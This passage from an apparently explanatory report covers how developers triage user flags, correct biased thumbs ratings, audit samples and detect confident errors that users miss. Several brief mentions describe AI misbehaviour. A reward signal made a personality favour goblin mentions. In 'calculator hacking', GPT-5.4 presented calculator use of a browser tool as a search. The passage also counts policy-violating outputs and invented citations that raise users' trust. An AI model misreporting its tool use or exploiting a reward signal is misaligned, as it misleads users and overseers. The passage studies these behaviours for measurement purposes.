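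### Sorting and grouping

Once the reviewer has the evidence, each flag goes into one of four categories:

| Category | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model fault | The model gives the wrong dose | Confirm it and look for similar answers |
| Correct but unwelcome | The model rightly warns against drinking with a medicine | Leave the facts alone and perhaps improve the tone |
| Product fault | The app cuts off the end of the answer | Send it to the product's engineers |
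| Unclear | The user refers to a document that the reviewer can't see | Keep it, but don't count it as confirmed |

The second category may be large. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether real complaints should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% qualified. The rest included requirements the user had not made clear at first, such as that a pasta recipe be vegan. These complaints came from follow-up messages, so the share could be quite different for flags.

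Users can also correctly notice a problem but mistake its cause. In spring 2026, they reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, but the problem had three causes, all of them changes to the product around the model. Counting those complaints as model failures would have led engineers to look for the problem in the model.

Grouping similar cases makes such causes easier to find, but similar symptoms may have different causes. In 2025, both Claude and Codex sometimes switched languages mid-answer. At Anthropic the cause was a misconfigured server, and at OpenAI it was a bug in a method for constraining the model's output. One cause can also produce different complaints. Anthropic believes the bug that made Claude Code forgetful also made users reach their usage limits sooner. Reviewers should therefore group flags by date, product version and platform as well as by symptom. In August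 2025, Anthropic saw negative reports spike on the day it changed how it distributed requests between servers, but did not immediately connect the two.

### Ranking by severity

If a thousand users complain that answers are too long, and one confirmed flag shows that the assistant told a parent to give a toddler ten times the safe dose of a medicine, the developer should investigate the dose first. A child could die if a single parent follows that advice, whereas the long answers waste about 17 hours in total if each user loses a minute.

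Ranking by number of flags would put these two problems in the opposite order. It would also favour topics on which users rate answers more often, and faults that are easy to notice. It is better to rank problems by how much harm would follow if someone acted on the answer, whether they could undo it, and how many people are likely to get a similar answer. Reviewers should also scan new flags for possible emergencies before removing duplicates, but an alarming flag still needs the same checks as any other before it counts as a confirmed failure.

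### Searching the unflagged answers

The last step is to look for the same fault in answers that nobody flagged. Suppose reviewers confirm 12 flags about wrong drug doses. They search the unflagged traffic for answers to similar questions and find 900. A pharmacist checks a random 200 of these and finds 60 wrong. That 30% error rate implies about 270 wrong answers among the 900, or more than 22 unflagged errors for every confirmed flag. Allowing for chance in the sample, the total is probably between 220 and 320.

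This estimate covers only what the search found. Reviewers should search for the type of question, because searching for the wrong doses they already know about would miss others. Estimating the failure rate for all traffic takes further work.

OpenAI investigated a vague complaint by looking for verbal habits in the model's output. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that users found ChatGPT oddly overfamiliar after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had similarly complained about the flattery of GPT-4o, an earlier model, in posts that Fortune reported. A safety researcher suggested including "goblin" and "gremlin" in the search. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but the increase did not seem alarming at the time.

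When the habit grew with a later model, another analysis showed that 66.7% of goblin mentions were in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, though these made up only 2.5% of all responses. Per response, that personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. The engineers then found that a reward signal meant to encourage the personality had favoured answers containing such creatures. They could not have found this from the original complaints alone.

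Privacy rules can make the search difficult. Anthropic limits engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects people who never agreed to a review, but it may also keep engineers from reading the answers that would show how far a fault has spread.

Developers can also reuse flagged conversations as tests. Feedbagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* quotes OpenAI as reporting 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Such tests are useful, but they can overstate a new model's improvement. If the old model's mistakes were partly random, even an equally unreliable new model would make fewer mistakes on these conversations, because they were selected for the old model's failures.

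### Mistakes by reviewers and model judges

Reviewers also make mistakes, particularly outside their own field. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues' annotators checked 110 revisions of answers with planted errors, they set aside 16 because they did not know the subject. They also said they could not rule out new errors in the revisions. Reviewers who know that a user flagged an answer may be too ready to find fault with it. Mixing in unflagged answers, without telling reviewers which are which, would help measure that bias.

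For offensive or stereotyped output, there may be no agreed correct answer. Practitioners told Deng and colleagues that they had to rely on other people's opinions to verify such reports, but that an unusual report could be an important signal, especially if it came from a marginalised group. If only one of five reviewers belongs to the group concerned, the other four may vote to dismiss a harm they don't recognise. Recording why the reviewers disagree is better than keeping only the result of the vote.

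Model judges can read far more flags than people can, but they should get narrow questions. Style is less likely to influence the answer to "Does this dose exceed the limit on the label?" than to "Which answer is better?" The choice of judge also matters. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to judge Qwen's revisions of answers with planted errors. Gemini chose the correct version in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error without a complaint, but in only 72.2% where it had needed one. A developer who has a model check flags about its own answers may therefore dismiss some of the most informative ones.

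A judge's mistakes can also cancel out in the total. Suppose a judge model checks all 900 dosing answers, of which 270 are wrong. If it catches 80% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the correct ones, it will mark 279 answers as wrong. That total is close to the true 270, but it leaves out 54 wrong answers and includes 63 correct ones.

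## Estimating the failure rate from flags

Once reviewers have confirmed some failures, the developer will want to know what share of all answers are bad. The developer can't work that out from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, even though they resemble survey responses.

### Why ratings alone are not enough

Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, and users send 500 thumbs-down and 500 thumbs-up. Assume for now that every rating is correct. It is tempting to conclude that half the answers are bad. That may be true, but a much better model could produce the same counts:

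| | If 10% of answers are bad | If 50% of answers are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of bad answers that users rate | 5% | 1% |
| Thumbs-down | 500 | 500 |
| Good answers | 90,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of good answers that users rate | 0.56% | 1% |
| Thumbs-up | 500 | 500 |

Collecting more ratings doesn't help. Ten times the traffic would bring about 5,000 of each, and both columns would still fit.

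What the developer lacks is a single number, k, which is how many times as often users rate a bad answer as a good one. If B is the share of answers that are bad, then:

B ÷ (1 − B) = (thumbs-down ÷ thumbs-up) ÷ k

When thumbs-up and thumbs-down are equal in number, the share of bad answers, B, is 1 ÷ (1 + k), where k is how many times as often users rate a bad answer as a good one. A k of 9 gives 10% bad answers and a k of 1 gives 50%. If k is about 2, as the BlenderBot data suggested, a third of the answers are bad. In some systems k is probably below 1. *StableDR* (2022), a paper on software that recommends items such as films or products, notes that users are more inclined to rate items they like. If users rated good answers twice as often as bad ones, k would be 0.5 and two-thirds of the answers in this example would be bad.

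Data are "missing not at random" when the chance of observing a value depends on the value itself. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of customer ratings, because whether customers submit a rating depends on the rating they would have given. Other gaps in the data are less harmful. If a faulty server lost half of all ratings regardless of their content, the rest would still be a fair sample of the ratings sent. If programmers rate more often than cooks, but each group is as likely to rate a good answer as a bad one, the developer can correct for the topic. According to *A Semi-Synthetic Dataset Generation Framework for Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2022), analysts can recover the true value in cases like these, but generally not when data are missing not at random.

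Chen and colleagues also show how little the ratings establish without further assumptions. In the example, 0.5% of all answers were bad if every unrated answer was good, and 99.5% were bad if every unrated answer was bad. The counts are consistent with any value in between. A developer who reports a narrower range from ratings has made an assumption about the users who didn't rate their answers.

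### Three ways to correct the ratings

Reweighting by topic corrects for users rating some topics more than others. The developer finds the share of thumbs-down among the ratings in each topic, then weights each topic by its share of all answers instead of its share of ratings:

B = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Here w₁ is the first topic's share of all answers, and d₁ is the share of its ratings that are thumbs-down. Suppose 20,000 of the answers are about coding and 80,000 are about cooking. Programmers send 800 ratings, half of them thumbs-down, and cooks send 200, a tenth of them thumbs-down. The raw share of thumbs-down is 42%, because programmers send most of the ratings. Reweighting gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%, or 18%. This estimate is right only if users within each topic rate good and bad answers equally often. If annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating than satisfied ones, 18% is still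 too high.

Inverse-probability weighting makes each rating stand for the unrated answers like it. If users rate one in twenty answers of a certain kind, each of those ratings counts as 20 answers:

B = (1 ÷ N) × (sum of 1 ÷ p over all thumbs-down)

The method counts each thumbs-down as 1/p bad answers, where p is the chance that the user would rate that particular answer, and divides the sum by N, the total number of answers. Suppose N is 100,000. If 10% of answers are bad and users rate 5% of the bad ones, the 500 thumbs-down correctly count as 10,000 bad answers. If half are bad and users rate 1% of the bad ones, the 500 thumbs-down correctly count as 50,000. Because both cases produce the same number of thumbs-down, the developer needs to know p to tell them apart. *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random* (2024) formally states that the method is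 unbiased when the estimated probabilities are accurate.

In practice, developers estimate p from what they can observe, such as the topic or the user's history, which doesn't include whether the answer was bad. If the developer uses each topic's overall response rate as p, inverse-probability weighting is the same calculation as reweighting by topic. In the example, each coding rating counts as 25 answers and each cooking rating as 400, and the result is again 18%.

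A hierarchical Bayesian model can include what the developer believes about users' habits. The developer starts with a prior, which describes how plausible different values are before anyone looks at the ratings. The calculation then gives more weight to values that would make the observed counts likely:

P(rates given counts) ∝ P(counts given rates) × P(rates)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and "rates" covers both the share of bad answers and the response rates for good and bad answers. The model is hierarchical because it uses the ratings from all topics to estimate the rates for each one. A topic with three ratings gets an estimate close to the average of the other topics, while a topic with 3,000 gets one based mostly on its own ratings. The model can account for annoyed users rating more often, but the result then depends on how well the developer guessed users' rating habits.

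### A test with simulated users

Morandi and Viswanathan compared these methods on data with quality labels. They drew 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 prompts, each with four model answers scored by GPT-4. They counted an answer as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10, and 62.5% of the 20,000 answers did. They then used software to group the prompts into 18 topics by meaning.

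The researchers hid the scores and simulated the users. In each topic, the simulated users had a fixed chance, between 2% and 12%, of rating a good answer and were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad one. Overall, they rated 16.7% of the answers, always truthfully.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 62.5% | |
| Plain share of thumbs-up | 26% | Not given |
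| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 38% | Not given |
| Bayesian, good and bad answers rated equally often within a topic | 36% | 33% to 40% |
| Bayesian, same two response rates in every topic | 85% | 83% to 86% |
| Bayesian, no topics | 37% | 19% to 59% |
| Bayesian, separate response rates in each topic, vague priors | 30% | 14% to 53% |
| Bayesian, separate response rates in each topic, rough values supplied | 55% | 38% to 72% |

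Only the last method's interval includes the true value. The rough values put the share of answers that users rate at about 7% for good answers and about 2.5 times that for bad ones, with a wide margin around each. The interval is still 34 percentage points wide, so it could show that a product is much better than its thumbs ratings suggest, but it would be little help in choosing between two versions of a model.

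The other methods fail because each topic provides two counts and has three unknowns. If a topic has n answers, of which a share q are good, and users rate a share g of the good answers and a share b of the bad ones, the expected counts are:

thumbs-up = n × q × g

thumbs-down = n × (1 − q) × b

The developer knows n and both counts, but not q, g or b. For almost any value of q, some pair of response rates will reproduce the counts. More topics don't help, since each one adds two counts and three unknowns. Assuming that g and b are equal removes one unknown, but the assumption was false in this test and led to an estimate of 36%. Assuming that g and b are the same in all 18 topics leaves 20 unknowns and 36 counts, which is solvable, but that assumption was also false and raised the estimate to 85%.

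A good fit to the ratings doesn't show which assumption is right. The model that estimated 36% predicted the observed ratings about as well as the one that estimated 55%. The researchers also repeated the simulation 50 times with new response habits. The interval from the model with rough values contained the truth every time. The interval from the model that assumed equal response rates was typically less than six points wide and never contained the truth, because it allowed for chance but not for a wrong assumption about who responds.

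### How far the test carries over to real products

The simulation favored the winning method by supplying it with a response rate of 7%, exactly the midpoint of the 2% to 12% range from which the researchers drew the simulated users' rates. Real developers can't look up the equivalent number for their own users. A rate of 7% would be badly wrong for a product like Google's Cider Chat, where users rate under 1% of answers.

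Morandi and Viswanathan do suggest a way to set the values from a dashboard. The developer doubles the share of answers with a thumbs-up to get the response rate for good answers, and divides thumbs-down by thumbs-up to get k. This shortcut assumes that about half the answers are good, so putting the resulting k into the equation for B above gives 50% bad answers whatever the counts were.

They reply that their priors are wide enough to absorb the error for any product with between 30% and 70% good answers, a range they consider wider than is reasonable for a commercial product. But their introduction cites a deployment where the feedback implied 34% quality and the corrected figure was 83%. If 83% of a product's answers are good and it gets twice as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up, k is nearly 10, while the shortcut gives 2. The true value in their test, 62.5%, was close enough to half that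 this problem hardly showed. Their advice to set the priors once and keep them fixed is more defensible, because the method could then reveal changes between versions if users' habits stay the same.

The correction can also make the estimate less accurate. When the simulated users rated good and bad answers equally often within each topic, inverse-probability weighting was off by 0.2 points, while the model with rough values was off by 12.5. When users were up to 30 times as likely to rate bad answers, inverse-probability weighting was off by 31 points and the model by 13. A developer therefore has to know roughly how biased the ratings are before choosing a correction.

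The amount of feedback was also unrealistic. At the upper end of the settings, the simulated users would rate every bad answer in a topic, whereas Morandi and Viswanathan cite response rates of 0.5% to 5% for real deployments. At Cider Chat's rate, the answers they analysed would have received about 61 ratings, or three or four per topic. A large product would have enough traffic to collect sufficient ratings, but it would still have to estimate three unknowns from every two counts.

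The researchers dropped the 49% of answers that the topic-grouping software could not place, arguing that forcing them into topics would have made the estimates worse. In a real product, though, the dropped half would include many of the answers to unusual requests, where models may well fail more often.

GPT-4's scores have known biases, such as a preference for long answers, but these matter less here because the same scores defined both the truth and the simulated ratings. The assumption that users always rate accurately is a more serious problem. Real users can sincerely approve of a false answer, and adjusting for response rates doesn't correct those ratings.

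### Using a model to judge unrated answers

The developer can also use the text of unrated answers as evidence about them. Chen and colleagues propose having a language model judge every conversation, rated or not, and using its verdicts to narrow the range of possible values.

In the example with 500 ratings of each kind, suppose a judge model marks 80% of the thumbs-down answers and 10% of the thumbs-up answers as bad. If it performs equally well on unrated answers, it will mark 17% of all answers as bad when the true share is 10%, and 45% when the true share is 50%, so the developer can now tell the two cases apart. The judge makes many mistakes, but the developer can estimate its error rates from the ratings and correct for them.

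This works only if, among answers of the same true quality, the judge's verdict is unrelated to whether the user left a rating. That could easily be false, because users tend to flag glaring errors, which are also easier for a judge to catch. Suppose the judge catches 80% of flagged errors but only 60% of all errors. The developer would estimate that 7% of answers are bad when the true rate is 10%, and 36% when it is 50%. Even these low estimates are much better than a range from 0.5% to 99.5%.

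Chen and colleagues tried the method on 3,300 Chinese customer-service dialogues that human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. They had language models play customers with different personalities to set how likely each person was to leave a rating. Using a judge narrowed the range for the average rating from 2.05 points to 0.23. The midpoint of the narrower range was off by 0.06 points on average.

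Factual yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer's problem was solved, gave the narrowest ranges. Asking the judge to imitate the particular customer gave wider ranges and risked bringing in personality traits that also affect whether someone leaves a rating.

The width of 2.05 implies that the simulated customers rated about half the dialogues, a far larger share than users of chat assistants rate. Nearly 70% of the dialogues also had a rating of 4, which probably made the average easier to estimate. The results are still encouraging, but the method needs to be tested on real customers, who have their own reasons for not leaving a rating.

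### What a random audit adds

A random audit avoids the problem of missing ratings because the developer, not the user, decides which answers get a verdict. If p is the share of sampled answers that reviewers find bad and n is the number they check, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

An audit of 400 answers easily separates the two cases that 1,000 ratings could not:

| | If 10% of answers are bad | If 50% of answers are bad |
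|---|---|---|
| Bad answers expected among the 400 | 40 | 200 |
| Margin of error | About 3 points | About 5 points |
| Typical result | 7% to 13% | 45% to 55% |

The margin of error would be almost the same if the model had given 100 million answers instead of 100,000. It depends on the size of the sample, and halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

The audit also makes the existing flags more useful because it lets us estimate their recall. If about 10% of answers are bad, there are about 10,000 bad answers, and the 500 thumbs-down give a recall of about 5%. Allowing for the margin of error, recall is probably between 4% and 7%. If half the answers are bad, recall is only 1%. Morandi and Viswanathan likewise recommend comparing the corrected estimate with a small set of human-labelled answers when one is available.

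The margin of error covers only the chance involved in which answers were sampled. Reviewers who miss a fifth of the bad answers and wrongly mark 5% of the good ones as bad would report a failure rate of about 12.5% when the true rate is 10%, and a larger sample would not fix that. A second review of some of the answers by people who know the subject would show roughly how large this error is.

Some answers may also have no chance of being sampled. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI samples ChatGPT traffic. The company excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow it to use their data for improving models. Several of these exclusions have good privacy reasons, but the resulting rates describe only the remaining traffic and wouldn't include, for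 example, a model's misreadings of uploaded contracts.

Auditors also have to decide whether to estimate the share of answers that are bad or the share of users who received a bad answer. Williams and colleagues draw user messages with equal probability, so a chat with fifty messages is fifty times as likely to contribute a message as a chat with one. This works for estimating the share of answers, but not the share of users.

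How much a model seems to have improved can depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 made more claims per response, so it had more chances to get one wrong.

Those figures come from conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says to expect much higher error rates in such conversations than in ordinary use, so the figures do not measure the share of all ChatGPT answers that contain errors.

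### Rare and severe failures

An audit of 400 answers is almost useless for measuring very rare failures. If one answer in 10,000 gives dangerous medical advice, the audit has about a 4% chance of including one. Finding none would only show that the rate is probably below 0.75%, which is 75 times the true rate. Reviewers would have to check about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A product that gives ten million answers a day would produce about a thousand of these failures daily.

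Automated graders make much larger samples possible. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, replacing the old model's answers with a new model's, and grading the new answers with software. Before GPT-5.5 launched, the company used a sample like this to estimate that about 0.056% of the model's outputs might violate OpenAI's harassment policy without other safeguards. A simple random sample would need about 170,000 outputs to measure a rate that low to within a fifth of its value.

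At such low rates, small grading errors matter a great deal. If a grader wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless outputs as harassment, it will report almost twice as many false cases as true ones. OpenAI's predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5 from the rates measured after release. But Williams and colleagues used the same graders for the predictions and the measurements, so the agreement doesn't show that the graders were right.

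The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting it as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the rate measured later was 35.2. Williams and colleagues think most of their largest errors come from differences between the simulation and the live product, such as different ways of generating answers or tools that behave unrealistically.

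Even a large sample can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so it still relies on tests designed to provoke severe failures.

Reviewers can instead check a larger share of the answers where failures are likely, then correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 answers concern drug doses. Reviewers check 200 of these and find 20 wrong, which implies about 100 wrong answers in that group. They also check 200 of the other 99,000 and find none wrong. The estimate for all traffic is then about 100 dangerous answers, or 0.1%.

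The estimate is weakest outside the dosing group, where a check of only 200 answers found no failures. Each of those answers represents 495, so a single failure would have raised the estimated total from 100 to almost 600. Even with none found, the failure rate there could be as high as about 1.5%, or nearly 1,500 answers. The targeted sample gives a decent estimate for drug doses, but the developer shouldn't present that estimate as the total.

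Researchers use the same idea, called importance sampling, to estimate how often a model will generate a rare output. They draw samples in a way that makes failures more common, then weight each sample according to how likely it was originally. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the altered sampling rarely produces some kinds of failure, the weights on those failures can become extremely large and make the estimate unreliable.

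Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead keep sampling from the original model but devote more of the sampling to partly written answers that seem to be heading for the failure. Another approach searches for inputs that trigger the failure. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), that search often finds no such inputs for the rarest failures, so the estimate falls to zero, which is particularly dangerous because readers may take it as good news.

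These methods estimate how likely a model is to fail on a given range of inputs, so a developer must still find out how often users send such inputs. User flags can help choose where to search. Confirmed flags also set a minimum for the number of failures, since twelve confirmed overdoses mean at least twelve bad answers, even if the audit found fewer.

### How to read a trend in flags

Developers often track flags over time, hoping that the bias stays constant and cancels out. Sometimes it does, but the way they report the trend can show a change that never happened. Suppose that in January users send 800 complaints about what a model can't do and 40 flags about users becoming emotionally dependent on it. The developer then releases a better model, and in June users send 300 capability complaints and still 40 dependence flags. Traffic is 100,000 answers in both months.

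| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Capability complaints | 800 | 300 |
| Dependence flags | 40 | 40 |
| Dependence flags as a share of both | 5% | 12% |
| Dependence flags per 100,000 answers | 40 | 40 |

Someone could truthfully report that the share of flags about dependence had more than doubled, even though the model's behaviour in this respect had not changed. The share can also fall while the problem gets worse. If dependence flags had doubled to 80 while capability complaints tripled to 2,400, the share would have fallen to about 3%.

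Dividing by the number of answers avoids this error. If traffic had doubled by June, 40 flags would mean half as many per answer. But if the new users came mostly for help with spreadsheets, we could infer little from that drop about people who use the model for company. The better denominator is the number of conversations in which dependence could plausibly arise, although someone has to define and count those.

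Counts this small also vary by chance. If the average stays at 40 flags a month, the monthly count will usually fall between about 28 and 52. A rise from 40 to 50 between two months is therefore weak evidence of a change, and among twenty categories checked each month, at least one will probably jump by chance.

Users' flagging habits may change even when the model doesn't. A news story about emotional dependence could lead people to flag conversations they would previously have ignored. The number of flags would then rise because recall, the share of failures that users flag, had improved. The same problem affects trends in rated conversations, including one Anthropic has reported for Claude.

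A developer can distinguish a change in the model's answers from a change in flagging by repeating a random audit with the same instructions and equally skilled reviewers. Answers can also change because users ask different things, so to see whether the model itself has changed, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same prompts.

Measuring a change in the failure rate takes larger audits than estimating the rate once, because the earlier and later estimates each have a margin of error. Two audits of 400 answers each can show a fall from 50% bad answers to 10%, but they can't reliably show a fall from 10% to 8%. Reviewers would need to check about 3,200 answers in each audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller fall.

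## Confident errors that users do not notice

Many of the bad answers that nobody flags are probably confident errors, false or invented statements that a model delivers in the same assured tone as true ones. People often call these errors hallucinations. Users can easily see when an answer breaks off halfway or switches language, but a wrong date looks just like a right one. Flags therefore undercount confident errors more than other faults, and a developer who relies on flags may fix problems in the wrong order.

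### Noticing, blaming and acting

Before users flag a failure, they have to notice it, blame the model for it, and decide to act. The chance of a flag is the product of three chances:

P(flag) = P(notice) × P(blame the model, after noticing) × P(act, after noticing and blaming)

For any one kind of failure, the result is its flag recall. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Obvious faults | Confident errors |
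|---|---|---|
| Number of failures | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Users who notice | 90% | 10% |
| Share of those who blame the model | 80% | 80% |
| Share of those who flag the answer | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a flag | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| Flags | 72 | 40 |

A dashboard that sorts problems by number of flags would put the obvious faults first, even though confident errors are five times as common. The only difference between the two columns is how many users notice. If the developer makes the flag button easier to find and twice as many people press it, the counts rise to 144 and 80, but the obvious faults still rank first.

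In practice, the other two factors probably vary too. A confident answer may make users doubt their own memory, so fewer of them blame the model. But someone who lost money by following an answer has more reason to complain than someone who saw a garbled sentence, which would partly make up for how few users notice confident errors.

Inverse-probability weighting could correct the flag totals only if the developer knew how many users notice errors, but users who miss an error leave no record of it.

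### What users report in app reviews

*My AI is Lying to Me* (Massenon, Gambo and colleagues, 2025), published in *Scientific Reports*, is the largest study of user complaints about hallucinations. It draws on about 3 million reviews of 90 mobile apps with AI features, written between January 2022 and December 2024. A first keyword filter kept about 350,000 reviews that mentioned AI, using words such as "chatbot" or "answer". A second narrowed these to about 20,000 that contained phrases such as "wrong info", "made up" and "makes no sense".

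A program then scored the remaining reviews on how likely they were to describe a hallucination. Matching phrases, related topics, negative wording and a low star rating all raised a review's score. Two researchers read 1,000 of the reviews and confirmed 350 as clear reports of hallucinations.

The study's headline figure of 1.75% is those 350 reports divided by the 20,000 reviews that passed both filters, not a share of AI answers or of all app reviews. The calculation treats the 19,000 unread reviews as containing no reports, even though the researchers confirmed 35% of the reviews they read.

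How far off this is depends on how the researchers chose the 1,000 reviews, which the paper describes in two conflicting ways. If they sampled at random within each app category, about 35% of the 20,000 reviews, or roughly 7,000, would be hallucination reports. If they took the highest-scoring reviews, the share is probably between 1.75% and 35%. The figure is easy to misread. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026), for example, cites it as the share of "AI error reports" that concerned hallucinations.

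The 350 confirmed reports fell into these types:

| Type of error | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| False facts | 38% |
| Nonsensical or irrelevant output | 25% |
| Invented details or sources | 15% |
| Contradictions, lapses of persona, malformed images and endless repetition | 22% together |

As in the Reddit study, these are shares of complaints. The annotators read the reviews without seeing the answers, so they could not check whether the complaints were right. More importantly, every reviewer had already noticed something wrong. The paper's example of a false fact is a travel app that called Paris the capital of England, which hardly anyone would miss. Far more people would miss a wrong closing day for a museum. Nonsense is also easy to spot, so it probably makes up a smaller share of all errors than of complaints.

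Reviews that reported hallucinations averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for other reviews that mentioned AI features. This suggests users take these errors seriously when they find them. But the scoring favoured reviews with low ratings, so if the researchers read the highest-scoring reviews, part of the gap comes from how the reviews were selected.

### How students say they find errors

Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 senior computer engineering students to describe hallucinations they had seen and how they recognised them. The most common complaint was wrong or non-existent sources, which made up nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about specific problems, followed by invented information. Several students said the model's confidence could mislead people, and one described code for an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board, that looked correct but failed when tested. Others had seen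 a model keep giving a wrong answer, or accept a student's mistaken correction.

The students made 96 useful comments about how they detect errors. Just over half described judging the answer by how it looked, most often by whether it seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. That works for nonsense but not for a plausible falsehood. The other 46% described checking the answer. Most of these checks used outside sources such as lecture slides, but 30% involved going back to the same model, for example by repeating the question. This can expose a guess that changes between attempts, but not an error the model repeats every time. Two students said they could not identify hallucinations.

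The question was about hallucinations the students had observed, so the answers cover only errors that somebody caught. Fake citations may top the list partly because a quick search will usually show whether a paper exists. An incorrect explanation of how a circuit works takes much longer to check. These students were also about to finish a technical degree, and many other users will be worse at spotting such errors.

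Some people don't know to look for errors. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), at least two participants seem to have first learned about hallucinations from the questionnaire's example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Encountering hallucinations did not always make people more cautious. Of all participants, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, while 31% described a significant loss.

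### Experiments with known errors

Researchers can learn more about noticing if they know in advance which answers are false. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, showed 560 Americans nine questions each, with three true answers, three containing minor errors and three containing major ones. Language models wrote all of them, and the researchers checked that the false ones really were false. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw three Google results for each question, and a third ran its own searches. Participants rated accuracy from 1 to 5:

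| | True answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| With search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| With their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated answers with minor errors only about a third of a point below true ones. They rated even answers with major errors at the middle of the scale, which suggests doubt more than rejection. With search results, the gap for minor errors roughly doubled. People still rated those answers above the midpoint, although about nine in ten sets of results included a correct answer.

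The same experiment suggests that helping users notice errors makes a product look worse. Participants who had search results rated the model about 3.3 out of 5 overall, while those who saw only the answers rated it 3.55. If thumbs-down ratings increase after a developer adds a search panel, users may be catching more mistakes even though the model is no worse than before.

More recent models produce similar results. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated the accuracy of true and false answers by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, they rated the false answers about 0.8 points lower than the true ones. The average across both was 3.5, which implies about 3.9 for the true answers and 3.1 for the false ones.

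Some participants also saw the model decline to answer, and they rated their satisfaction with these refusals between 1.2 and 1.9 out of 5, well below their ratings for false answers. A model that declines to answer may therefore get more thumbs-down than one that gives a false answer.

Neither experiment measures how often people notice errors in everyday use, because a rating of 3.1 could come from a mixture of people who were sure, unsure and fooled. Participants in both experiments rated the accuracy of every answer, which probably made them more suspicious than usual. But they had no stake in the questions, and someone planning to act on an answer might check it more carefully. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so some false answers may have matched what people already believed.

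Students have particular difficulty noticing a chatbot's errors because they ask about things they don't yet understand. Stevens News describes a chatbot for teaching introductory statistics that researchers programmed to make some errors, to see whether learners would detect them. According to the abstract of the resulting paper, *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, the errors affected some learners more than others. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, give three reasons from earlier research why learners miss errors: they trust the chatbot too much, have too much to think about at once, and put quick results ahead of learning. Each of these would make learners less likely to notice errors, and no change to the feedback button would help.

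### Expertise and cited sources

People who know the right answer notice a wrong one more easily, but feeling knowledgeable may not help. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) looked at what happened when a chatbot gave people an incorrect answer. Participants who considered themselves familiar with the topic were less likely to end up with the correct answer, perhaps because they saw less need to check. Those who trusted the chatbot more were also less likely to end up with it, while those with greater digital literacy were more likely to.

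In the 2025 experiment, participants who enjoyed analytical thinking gave lower accuracy ratings than other participants did to answers with major errors, but not to those with minor ones. They were more confident in their judgements throughout.

Education and experience with AI can also increase trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults identical information, labelled either as AI-generated or as ordinary search results. People trusted the AI version less on average, but graduates, people with experience in technology industries and frequent users of AI trusted it more than other participants did. Greater trust does not necessarily mean missing more errors, since a graduate may have good reasons for it. However, the ChatGPT survey found that frequent users also give more ratings, so the people who send the most flags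 may be among the less suspicious users.

Cited sources make an answer look more reliable whether or not they support it. Li and Aral found that reference links increased trust equally whether they were valid, broken or invented. The effect was larger for people with less education. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a live test of answers with zero, one or five citations and found that even random citations raised trust.

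Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations. They may have found that a source did not support the answer, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. Either way, an invented source makes an error less suspicious to users who don't look it up, so the resulting flags would come from the small number who do and can then prove the error much more easily.

Showing other users' ratings can have a similar effect. When Li and Aral told participants that between 65% and 95% of users had found an answer helpful, they trusted it more, even though the percentages were chosen at random. A product that displays its thumbs-up ratings may therefore make the next user less likely to look for a mistake, and so less likely to flag one.

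### Late discoveries

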